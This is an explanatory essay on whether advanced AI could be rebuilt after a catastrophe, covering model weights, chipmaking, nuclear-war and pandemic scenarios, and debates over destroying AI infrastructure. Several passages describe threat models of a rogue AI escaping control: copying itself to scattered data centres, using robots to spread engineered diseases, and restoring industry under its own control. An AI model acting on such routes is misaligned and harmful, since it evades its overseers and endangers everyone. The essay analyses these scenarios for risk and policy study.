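# Could Advanced AI Be Rebuilt After a Catastrophe?

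## What advanced AI is made of and what rebuilding it would mean

In late 2026, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly means large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then hold a conversation, write software, prove theorems and work through long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the strongest models. These companies depend on chips that very few factories can make and on data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. A large enough catastrophe would take much of that away, and it is unclear whether anyone could then build such systems again.

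The question arises in two scenarios. An AI might cause the catastrophe, for instance by escaping its developers' control or helping someone make a weapon, and industry might collapse in the process. Or people might inflict the destruction, or accept it, to stop an AI they consider even more dangerous. The physical damage could be much the same, but survivors who had wrecked their own industry to get rid of AI would have a reason to forbid it afterwards, whereas an AI that caused the catastrophe might still be running.

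### The parts of a frontier system

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, needs seven things: weights, a training method, data, accelerators, a data centre, electricity and staff. The weights, method and data are information, and copying them costs almost nothing. Somebody has to build the accelerators and the data centre, supply the electricity and teach the staff.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. During inference, the process of producing a reply, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications with the weights to get the next fragment of text, and repeats. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one reply takes around 100 trillion calculations. For a free chatbot, that uses about 0.6 watt-hours of electricity,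 less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds.

Training is the far larger computation that finds the weights. The computer starts with more or less random weights, guesses the next fragment of an existing text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. By Ostrovsky's figures, training a recent frontier model takes about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, as many as producing a trillion replies. Developers then refine the model on narrower tasks, a stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to techniques applied after the initial training.

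The training method consists of the code and settings used to train a model. Much of it is public. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of fairly small models, comes with complete training configurations and describes training on about 6.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of broad text, followed by 4.2 trillion more with a larger share of mathematics and code. The leading American companies publish much less. People who had a working method could skip many of the failed experiments that went into finding it. Ostrovsky reports estimates that the final training run used less than a quarter of the research and development computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest went to trials, failed approaches and unreleased models.

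The training data for a frontier model amounts to a significant share of all the text on the internet, but text is compact. At roughly four bytes per token, the 10.5 trillion tokens used to train the LLM-jp-4 models would take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard drives.

Weights are even more compact. In November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model online for anyone to download. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that there are 2.8 trillion of them. If each weight takes up four bits, as in the model's predecessor, the whole file would be about 1.4 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive.

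Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, contrasts open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can reach only through a paid connection to the company's own computers. Open-weight models come from Europe as well as China. The French company Mistral released one with a trillion weights in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). These models are not far behind closed ones. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's July 2026 technical summary of K3.1 Pro's predecessor, lists a score of 88.3 on a test of command-line computer work, against 88.0 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was wider on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where Kimi K3 scored 43.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3, both without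 tools.

Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model after its release. Cumulative downloads of Chinese open-weight language models have passed 10 billion, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Download counts overstate the number of separate copies, since one user may download the same file many times, and most of the downloads were presumably of much smaller models. But even if only one download in ten thousand left a lasting copy, there would be a million copies.

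Advanced AI also needs accelerators, which cannot be copied cheaply. An accelerator is a chip built to do the huge numbers of simple, simultaneous calculations that AI requires. The best-known kind is the graphics processor, or GPU. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) counts roughly 20 million accelerators shipped by late 2025. One of Nvidia's sold for $34,000 in 2022, and a current chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. Ordinary devices cannot replace accelerators for training. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the calculations behind Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025, and would run out of memory anyway.

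Developers therefore pack accelerators together by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres. A standard cabinet a little over two metres tall holds 72 of Nvidia's GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, so liquid coolant has to flow through metal plates on the chips to remove the heat. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost about $32 billion including equipment and need a few thousand construction workers for around two years. Construction can be much faster when the supply chain is intact, and xAI reportedly finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

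The electricity has to be steady as well as plentiful. At full size, the Abilene site will need about as much as the population of Seattle uses. Epoch AI says sites like this usually combine a grid connection with on-site gas turbines and keep diesel generators in reserve.

A developer also needs researchers who can judge which experiments are worth trying and engineers who can keep many thousands of chips working in step. They in turn depend on the technicians who work in power stations and chip factories. Some of what these people know is in papers and manuals, but some is tacit knowledge, skill that people pass on by working together and have never written down. Even Nvidia does not make its own chips. Epoch AI explains that most chip designers send their blueprints to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC instead of trying to replicate its know-how.

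### How a factory makes the chips

A chip factory, or fab, starts with thin polished discs called wafers, which a supplier slices from a bar of very pure silicon. ASML, the Dutch firm that builds the key machines, describes the next steps in *Semiconductor manufacturing process steps*. The fab lays a thin film on the wafer and covers the film with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine prints a pattern onto the coating, chemicals or plasma etch the pattern into the film, and a beam of charged atoms changes how parts of the silicon conduct electricity. Workers and machines repeat this cycle for many layers, then cut up the wafer and package the chips.

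Lithography sets the limit on how small the features can be. The machine is in essence a projector: it shines light through a mask that carries the pattern, and its optics shrink the image onto the wafer, as ASML's *Lithography principles* describes. The smallest feature it can print follows the Rayleigh criterion,

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in, and k₁ is a factor that depends on the process. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The older deep ultraviolet machines work at 193 nanometres or more, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines at 13.5. Leading-edge chips, those from the most advanced process in volume production, depend on EUV.

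EUV light is hard to make and handle. Inside the machine, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma that emits EUV light. ASML says this happens 50,000 times a second. Almost every material absorbs the light, including glass lenses, so it has to travel through a near-vacuum between mirrors. The German firm ZEISS supplies the optics, and each component must sit within a nanometre of its correct position, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. TRUMPF, the German company that makes the laser, says the finished machine weighs 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts.

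A surviving EUV machine would be of limited use without the companies that supply its parts. Tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* reports that today's machines run for well over a year before the operator has to replace it. An undamaged fab would still need the firm that makes the mirrors, and that firm needs its own suppliers. Silicon Canals reports that ASML listed 5,100 suppliers in its 2025 annual report. A frontier accelerator also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and specialised kind, and a packaging process that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* treats both as critical inputs alongside the processor. Only a few companies can do any of this work, and nearly all leading-edge AI chips pass through TSMC.

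### Three things "rebuild" can mean

**Running again** means starting a saved model on computers that still exist. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights to produce each fragment of text, which reduces the arithmetic, but the computer must still keep all of them readily available. That is too much for a home graphics card, but a rack of servers can do it. TechNode reports that Huawei's AI systems can also run the model, so a survivor would not depend on Nvidia equipment. Smaller models need less powerful hardware, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. Someone with a saved file, a few working machines and a generator could therefore run an advanced model even if no factory anywhere could make replacement chips.

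**Training again** means producing a new model comparable to the lost ones, still using existing chips. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion weights whose developers planned for about 70 days of training on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Those chips would fill about eight 72-chip cabinets. At 1,000 watts each, they would draw half a megawatt, or perhaps a little over a megawatt with cooling and other equipment in the building, which a small surviving power plant could supply. This example somewhat understates the difficulty of rebuilding, because frontier developers use hundreds of times as many chips, and the Korean team could buy spare parts and hire experienced people.

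**Full rebuilding** means restoring the industry that makes leading-edge chips. Suppose the data centre in Abilene, Texas, survived with its staff and power supply, but the fabs of East Asia and ASML's works in the Netherlands did not. The staff could load a saved model the same day and train a new one within months. They could not make new accelerators, the machines that print them, or the mirrors inside those machines. They could therefore rebuild AI in the first two senses but not the third, at least until somebody restored a supply chain of thousands of firms. They would lose the first two abilities as well once their chips wore out.

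### How much is gone, and who is left

The answers depend on the extent of the damage, and three levels cover most of the range.

- **Regional loss:** East Asian chipmaking is gone and the rest of the world's industry still works. A war over Taiwan that spread to its neighbours could do this. TSMC's main fabs and the Korean memory plants go, but ASML, the American chip designers and most of the accelerators already in use outside the region remain.
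- **Hemispheric loss:** most of the industry of the northern hemisphere is gone. Countries such as Australia, Brazil and South Africa still have farms, universities and at least part of their power grids, but the firms that supplied them with chips and chipmaking machines no longer exist.
- **Global collapse:** industry is gone everywhere and at least 99% of people are dead. Out of a little over eight billion, that leaves some 80 million at most, roughly the population of Germany, scattered over the whole Earth.

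Surviving people are the obvious candidates to rebuild at every level. Surviving AI systems might help them or, in the extreme case, rebuild without them. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems with enough machines and industry to keep copying themselves if every human suddenly died. Cotra does not think any exist yet.

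The last distinction is between delaying advanced AI and preventing it, which means that nobody, human or machine, ever builds it again. To establish a delay, it is enough to find one necessary step that would take a long time to restore. Prevention is a much stronger claim, because it requires every later society to fail to build advanced AI or choose not to. Survivors might ban AI and keep to the ban, but then the ban would be what prevented it, and a society can adopt a ban without a catastrophe. Delays also differ enormously in length. Ten years might give governments time to negotiate, while ten thousand would outlast every institution that now exists.

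Which sense of "rebuild" matters depends on the concern. If the concern is that a particular dangerous model could return, what matters is whether it could be run again, and a single surviving copy and a few working servers would be enough to do that on a small scale. If the concern is whether civilisation could ever regain the ability to make new AI systems, existing chips would help only for a while, and the answer depends on whether anyone can make more.

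## The argument that mass destruction would stop a dangerous AI

If an advanced AI would kill everyone, then even a war that killed billions of people could look like the lesser evil, provided it put an end to AI. That reasoning takes one sentence, but it depends on five premises:

1. The destruction reaches what AI depends on, such as data centres, chip factories, power stations and the people who run them.
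2. It leaves no trained models with machines that can run them.
3. The people who survive cannot rebuild advanced AI for a very long time.
4. Surviving AI systems cannot rebuild it either.
5. The time gained is worth the cost.

### How each premise could fail

A war can kill huge numbers of people without destroying what AI depends on. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) advise governments to put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on a data centre would spare the population. That distance might also protect the data centres from an attack on the cities, although they could still lose power, or an electromagnetic pulse could destroy their electronics. If a war devastated East Asia, developers elsewhere could still train models with the millions of accelerators they already have.

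The argument also fails if someone can run a saved model again. A war would be unlikely to erase every copy of the open-weight models, so it would have to destroy the machines that can run them instead. A closed model is more vulnerable because its developer keeps the weights in far fewer places, but a thief might have taken a copy, or the model might have made its own. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a rogue AI that copies itself to scattered data centres. An AI dangerous enough to make anyone consider a war is also the most likely to have done this.

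Survivors might rebuild sooner than the argument assumes. In *One Hundred Opinions on Nuclear War*, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish expects civilisation to recover even from an all-out nuclear war. He allows that recovery could be slow and whole technologies and supply chains could disappear, but thinks people would eventually rebuild them. This is a brief opinion, not a detailed forecast. If it is right, mass destruction would only delay a dangerous AI.

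If surviving AI systems could rebuild, mass destruction would help them. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch a scenario in which an AI takes over robots, uses them to spread engineered diseases, and then slowly restores industry under its own control, over periods much longer than a human life. In that scenario the AI kills most people before it rebuilds, and a nuclear war would do much of that killing for it. The AI would have to be self-sufficient, though. Cotra does not think any current AI is, but the argument is usually about future systems.

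The destruction might also do everything its supporters hoped and still not be worth it. Let *p* be the chance that AI would otherwise kill everyone, *q* the chance that it would still do so after the destruction, and *D* the share of people that the destruction itself would kill. If the aim is to save as many as possible of the people alive today, the destruction helps only if

(1 − D) × (1 − q) > 1 − p

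The left side is the expected share of people who survive if the destruction happens, and the right side is the expected share who survive if it doesn't. If a war killed half of humanity, *p* would have to be above 50% even if the war removed the danger from AI completely. In a global collapse that killed at least 99% of people, *p* would have to be above 99%.

Someone who counts future generations might accept a huge number of deaths for a modest reduction in the risk of extinction, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. But delaying AI would benefit future generations only if AI were less dangerous when it returned and humanity could recover from the destruction. This reasoning also weighs killing billions of people against other harms, while many moral views would forbid it whatever the outcome.

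### What prevention needs and delay does not

As worded above, the premises support only a long delay. Prevention needs much stronger versions of them.

| Premise | For prevention | For a delay |
|---|---|---|
| The destruction reaches what AI depends on | It closes every route to advanced AI | It removes one necessary step that takes a long time to restore |
| No usable models and machines remain | Nothing remains that could ever help someone build more | Some can remain, if the danger comes from future models and nobody can train those |
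| Surviving people cannot rebuild | Neither they nor any of their descendants ever do | They need at least as long as the intended delay |
| Surviving AI cannot rebuild | It never does | It needs at least as long as the intended delay |
| The result is worth the cost | A permanent end to advanced AI justifies the deaths | A limited amount of time justifies the deaths |

The biggest difference is that someone who fears a model that already exists cannot tolerate old models still running on old chips, while someone who wants to delay the next, more powerful generation of AI can.

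Prevention also becomes harder to sustain over time. Suppose the survivors had only a 1% chance of rebuilding advanced AI in any given century. The chance that somebody had rebuilt it would be about 10% after a thousand years and about 63% after ten thousand. For prevention to last, the chance per century would have to keep falling towards zero, and it is hard to see how a single act of destruction could cause that. The survivors would have to lose a resource they could never replace, or keep a ban in force indefinitely.

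### The exchange about nuclear war

The argument appears in nearly this form in the comments on *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a LessWrong forum post that predates ChatGPT and that its author no longer endorses. The author asked readers to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, would arrive before anyone knew how to align it, that is, get it to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. The author's own suggestions were comparatively mild. They included raising spending on alignment research to $2 billion a year, tightening export controls and persuading the leading researchers to hold back, but the last was American sanctions and possibly military action against countries that broke the rules.

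One commenter went much further, arguing that anyone who holds four beliefs should try to bring about an all-out nuclear war between the United States and China, which "would be very unlikely to destroy humanity". The beliefs are that AGI is coming very soon, that alignment research has almost no chance of succeeding in time, that unaligned AGI would quickly kill everyone, and that only outcomes make an act right or wrong (consequentialism). The comment reads more like a challenge to people who hold these beliefs than like a plan.

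None of the four beliefs implies that a war would stop AI. Together they mean that AI is dangerous and that outcomes are what count. The commenter adds that humanity would survive, but the claims about models, machines and rebuilding are missing. The commenter also suggests moving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on alignment, to New Zealand so that its research could continue after the war, which would make sense only if AI were going to come back. The comment is therefore an argument for delay, and it depends on alignment researchers making more progress after the war than they did before it.

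Another commenter doubted this, replying that war "just delays the problem" and probably leaves civilisation in a worse position to solve alignment when the problem returns. This commenter preferred to reduce the world's supply of computing power, by military means if necessary, and to use the time gained for alignment research and better government. The writer of a further reply worried that AI might then advance suddenly once people had rebuilt the computers, but soon became unsure about this.

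Elsewhere in the thread, someone imagined NATO and China agreeing to dismantle every computing facility able to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and to close all the major chip factories. This would remove the hardware AI depends on without killing anybody. The writer did not think governments would ever agree to it, but thought a small group with a homemade cluster would pose little danger afterwards, since AGI still required at least one key insight. This assessment of the danger is less plausible now that people can download a model with trillions of weights.

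### Yudkowsky's article

People sometimes attribute the case for nuclear war to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded MIRI. On 29 March 2023, he published an article in TIME responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He thought the letter asked for far too little, and expected that building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would kill everyone.

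In the article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the participating governments should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. Yudkowsky also wrote that diplomats should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

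Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* presented this as a call to threaten countries with nuclear attack. Yudkowsky rejected that reading on 31 March, in a note that now accompanies a repost of his article. He wrote that the article "did not suggest nuclear strikes" against countries that refused to sign. The strike would use conventional weapons, and the nuclear risk was that the other side might retaliate. Yudkowsky thought the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense.

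Vice's headline has some basis, because Yudkowsky did rank extinction by AI as worse than nuclear war. But that ranking does not imply that a nuclear war would stop AI. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on the moratorium and the tracking of chips to do that, with the destruction of a single data centre as a last resort. Enforcement might lead to a nuclear war, which would probably wreck the moratorium as well, since the governments enforcing it would be fighting for their own survival.

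MIRI's later work puts more weight on inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task), potentially for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a hundredth of what a recent frontier model takes. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would offer reluctant countries incentives and, if those failed, use tools such as economic sanctions.

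Scher and colleagues also estimate how much delay narrower agreements would provide. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The longer delay they want depends on inspectors, intelligence agencies and functioning governments, and a general catastrophe would destroy much of this.

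### Sabotage of single projects

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that no great power can safely let a rival build a superintelligence, since the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. A state that seeks dominance through AI should therefore expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which should discourage it from trying.

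The possible responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Most of their advice is about keeping a conflict small. They say states should make these steps clear in advance and let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers.

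This strategy does not require erasing every model or leaving survivors unable to rebuild. The target country keeps its engineers, its chip suppliers and most of its data centres, and could start again within months or years. But the state that carried out the sabotage also survives and can repeat it. After a general catastrophe, nobody might be left with the means to notice a new project, let alone stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff would postpone superintelligence, and they do not intend it to last for decades.

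### Threats against nuclear states

Critics of Yudkowsky's article objected that a threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country would raise the risk of war without stopping AI. If China gave the United States six months to close its leading AI company or face airstrikes, American leaders would probably suspect a bluff. They would also fear that giving in would invite more demands from China and other countries. They might hide their data centres and speed up AI research, hoping to defend themselves. When the deadline came, China would have to either attack a nuclear power or back down, which would make its next threat less credible.

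Yudkowsky partly answers this in his clarification. A coalition would announce its policy well in advance, and a country that knew the coalition would act might never start building. In his view, vagueness is more dangerous, because a government that expects its opponents to back down may blunder into a war. He cites Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent for attacking a dangerous facility in another country. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the strike is weak evidence about threats against countries that do. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

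Someone who thinks extinction by AI is nearly certain can reply more simply that even a badly flawed threat is better than doing nothing. Suppose a strike had a 30% chance of starting a war that killed half of humanity, so that *D* in the earlier formula averages 15%, and suppose it removed only a fifth of the danger from AI. If the chance of extinction by AI were 99%, the strike would raise the share of people who could expect to survive from 1% to about 18%. If the chance were 10%, the strike would lower that share from 90% to about 78%. The two sides can therefore agree about how dangerous the strike is and still disagree about whether to carry it out. But if the critics are right that threats would leave the danger from AI as high as before, the strike would not raise the share of expected survivors, however likely extinction is.

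The same reasoning shows why the argument for mass destruction can tempt a very pessimistic person. At a 99% chance of extinction, a war certain to kill half of humanity would pass the test if it brought the danger from AI below 98%. The result therefore depends heavily on the chance of extinction, which nobody knows how to measure. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put it at around 10%, and consider even that unacceptable. At 10%, any action that kills more than a tenth of humanity fails the test, even if it removes the danger from AI entirely.

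## What different catastrophes destroy

How far a catastrophe would set back AI depends less on how many people it kills than on which of three things is missing afterwards: people who can run the machines, the equipment itself, or the connections between them. Those connections include trade in spare parts and chemicals, the electricity grid, and the networks that let engineers in different countries work on the same problem. A disease could kill half of humanity without damaging a single accelerator, while a war over Taiwan could kill a far smaller share and stop the supply of leading-edge chips.

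Connections are usually the easiest of these to restore, if both ends still exist. New equipment has to come from factories, which are equipment too, and new experts need teachers and years of practice. But one kind of loss soon causes the others. Machines break down when nobody maintains them, and people in cities go hungry when deliveries stop.

| Catastrophe | People | Equipment | Connections |
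|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | Deaths everywhere | Undamaged, but short of operators | Weaken as staff die or stay at home |
| Long failure of power grids | Alive at first | Mostly undamaged, but idle | Power fails, then trade and communications |
| Nuclear war | Mass deaths in the countries under attack, perhaps famine elsewhere | Heavy losses in the countries under attack | Trade collapses far beyond the war zone |
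| Failed AI takeover | Depends on the method | Depends on the method, and the AI may still control some of it | Both sides have reasons to attack them |

### A pandemic leaves machines without operators

A pandemic that killed most people would leave the fabs, data centres and power stations standing, with their spare parts and manuals. A few technicians could keep one rack of servers running a saved model for years by taking parts from other racks. Training a new model would need a larger team but no new chips.

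Full rebuilding is much more sensitive to the death toll, because chipmaking needs many kinds of expert at once. Suppose it depends on 50 specialities with ten experts each, and the disease kills at random. If *d* is the share of people who die, the chance that every speciality keeps at least one expert is

(1 − *d*¹⁰)⁵⁰

If half of humanity dies, that chance is about 95%. If 90% die, it is about one in two billion. With a hundred experts in each speciality, the survivors would almost certainly keep all 50 specialities if 90% of people died, but would almost certainly lose some if 99% died. These numbers are invented. People from neighbouring fields could relearn some of what was lost, but a single expert cannot run a fab and may be on the wrong continent. Still, an industry might suffer little permanent damage from deaths up to some level, then be wrecked if the toll goes much higher.

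An island that closed its borders in time might keep its whole workforce. Like a country that had escaped a nuclear war, it would have operators but no foreign suppliers. Unlike after a nuclear war, though, the suppliers' factories and warehouses would still exist, and the islanders could eventually fetch what they needed.

### A long power failure

A grid failure does not harm people or machines at first. Data centres with their own generators could keep running saved models for as long as fuel arrived. Chip production would be harder to sustain, because even a chipmaker with its own power station would depend on thousands of suppliers, most of which would have no electricity.

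The harm from a power failure would depend heavily on how long it lasted. *An Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of 'Nodes of Persisting Complexity'* (King and Jones, 2021) lists communications, water supply and manufacturing among the things that depend on electricity. Large cities also rely entirely on automated wastewater systems and industrial food production. A few days without power would make people uncomfortable, but many months without it might kill large numbers of them, including the engineers needed to repair the grid.

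Repairs also need specialised parts, and King and Jones note that these come partly from worldwide supply chains. If one continent lost power, factories elsewhere could send replacements. If every continent lost it, the factories that make the replacements would have no electricity either. Engineers would have to start with small local grids, perhaps around hydroelectric dams, and expand from there. This would probably be slow, but they would have intact machines to connect, so a grid failure alone seems more likely to delay rebuilding than to prevent it.

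### Nuclear war leaves operators without suppliers

Unlike a pandemic, nuclear war destroys both people and equipment in the countries under attack. Countries such as Brazil or Australia might still have working data centres and reliable power, but no way to buy more AI accelerators.

All leading-edge chipmaking is in the northern hemisphere, and the likely wars would be fought there too. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, sets out four scenarios, all in the northern hemisphere. The largest is an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers. The others involve 400 warheads, 150 warheads in a war between regional powers, and a single detonation.

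A country can also lose its chip industry without being a target. One much-studied model of a war between the United States, its allies and Russia assumes attacks on France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and China. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are not on that list, so TSMC, the Korean memory makers and ASML might not be bombed. But ASML depends on German firms for its mirrors and lasers, so the surviving fabs could not replace their machines when they wore out. In practice, Taiwan might be attacked too, since it is one of the most likely causes of a war between the United States and China.

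Data centres are more spread out than fabs. Many of the largest are in the United States and China, but others are in southern countries that none of these scenarios includes. A nuclear war could therefore much more plausibly end the production of new accelerators than destroy all the existing ones.

### Famine and the dispute over soot

The worst effects of a nuclear war might reach countries that no bomb hit. Burning cities would send up soot. In the lower atmosphere, soot falls or washes out within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years, spread around the world and block sunlight.

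In linked models of climate, crops and fisheries, a war between India and Pakistan with 500 warheads and 47 million tonnes of soot kills 164 million people directly and leaves 2.5 billion without food by the end of the second year. A war of the United States and its allies against Russia, with 4,400 warheads and 150 million tonnes of soot, kills 360 million directly and leaves 5.3 billion without food by the same point, out of a modelled world population of 6.7 billion. In the larger war, farmland cools by almost 15°C on average at the worst point, and the main crops provide about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war.

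These totals assume that countries stop trading food, that stored food runs out in the first year, and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could feed everyone if people ate the crops that now feed livestock, wasted nothing and shared food equally across borders. Much of that war's famine would therefore come from the loss of trade and from how people used the remaining food. In the larger war, there would be too little food for everyone even if people shared it equally.

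The main dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. The National Academies did no modelling of their own, but reviewed each step from detonation to famine and found large gaps:

- Nobody knows well how much fuel a modern city contains or how much of it would burn. Building materials have changed, and rubble burns differently from standing buildings.
- Models often fail to predict how fires spread and how high their smoke rises. Many earlier climate studies simply assumed a height.
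- Rain might remove much of the soot on its way up. How much depends on the size, shape and coating of the particles, which are also uncertain.

Smoke from large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 absorbed sunlight, warmed and rose high into the stratosphere, where it lasted for months. This is some evidence for the mechanism, but those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the amount from the smallest war in the famine models. They are weak evidence on whether burning cities would send up millions of tonnes.

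The size of the war is uncertain too. According to the National Academies, many older studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than today's stockpiles would allow. Some also assumed that countries would use their whole arsenals, when the National Academies consider about half more likely. Their own largest scenario uses fewer than half as many warheads as the 4,400-warhead war. The damage might not fall by half, because once smoke is thick enough, adding more blocks little extra light. The National Academies give no temperature or death toll for any of their scenarios, and they leave out radioactive fallout.

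If a large nuclear war sent up little soot, it would probably cause a hemispheric loss and leave southern countries with enough food to keep their universities and power stations open. If it sent up 150 million tonnes, most engineers outside the war zone might starve. Even then, the models project about a billion survivors, over ten times as many as in a global collapse.

### Where industry might survive

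King and Jones asked which countries could remain complex societies while the rest of the world lost much of its complexity. They began with the 20 countries that rank highest on an index of resilience to climate change, then scored each country from one to five on farmland per person, distance from large foreign populations, and self-sufficiency in energy and manufacturing. Five countries scored more than ten points in total, and King and Jones call these potential "nodes of persisting complexity". The table shows them alongside five others that matter to AI.

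| Country | Farmland | Isolation | Energy and manufacturing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Australia | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Ireland | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Iceland | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| United States | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Japan | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

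The places most likely to keep an industrial society mostly don't make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. New Zealand, which King and Jones consider the strongest candidate, has limited manufacturing and an economy based largely on farming and raw materials. Its Manapouri hydroelectric scheme, built together with an aluminium smelter, could supply about 800 megawatts for other uses if the smelter closed. That is enough to power several hundred clusters like the one used for the Korean model described earlier, so New Zealand would run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity.

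The scores are subjective, as King and Jones acknowledge, and they were not designed for nuclear war. The United Kingdom is on the list because of its farmland, industry and position off the European mainland, but it has nuclear weapons and would be an obvious target. Iceland and Ireland might avoid attack, but the famine models predict the steepest crop losses at high northern latitudes. Australia and New Zealand look better placed both to avoid attack and to keep growing food. Australia is an exception even in the 150-million-tonne case, because its wheat harvest holds up in the models, although large numbers of refugees might arrive. Brazil and South Africa were not among the 20 countries, so their absence from the list is not evidence against them.

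King and Jones also assume that domestic manufacturing could keep grids working to some extent, though they admit this is doubtful if global supply chains fail. All five of their leading candidates import liquid fuel, so they would lose most road freight and aviation. A country could meet their standard by maintaining electricity and clean water, but whether it could then rebuild the rest of modern industry is a separate, harder question.

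### A failed AI takeover

An AI that tried to seize power and failed would probably do its damage through something already on this list, such as a disease, a war or an attack on power grids. But copies of the AI might still be running afterwards, so survivors could have good reason to distrust the machines they needed for recovery. The fight against the AI might also have done as much harm as the AI itself.

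*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an attack would disrupt connections first. It could shut down a grid or halt trade while leaving most people alive and most equipment repairable. Past cyberattacks give little reason to expect it to destroy industry. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) explains that publicly known operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. But Sulmeyer also expects AI to change the conditions that have limited them, so the past may be a poor guide.

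A disease would suit a self-sufficient AI better than a war, because it would kill people but leave the equipment. An AI that still depended on people would lose the workers who maintain it. An AI that started a nuclear war would also risk losing its data centres and suppliers.

### Using an electromagnetic pulse against a rogue AI

People might also cause the destruction while fighting a rogue AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics on the ground.

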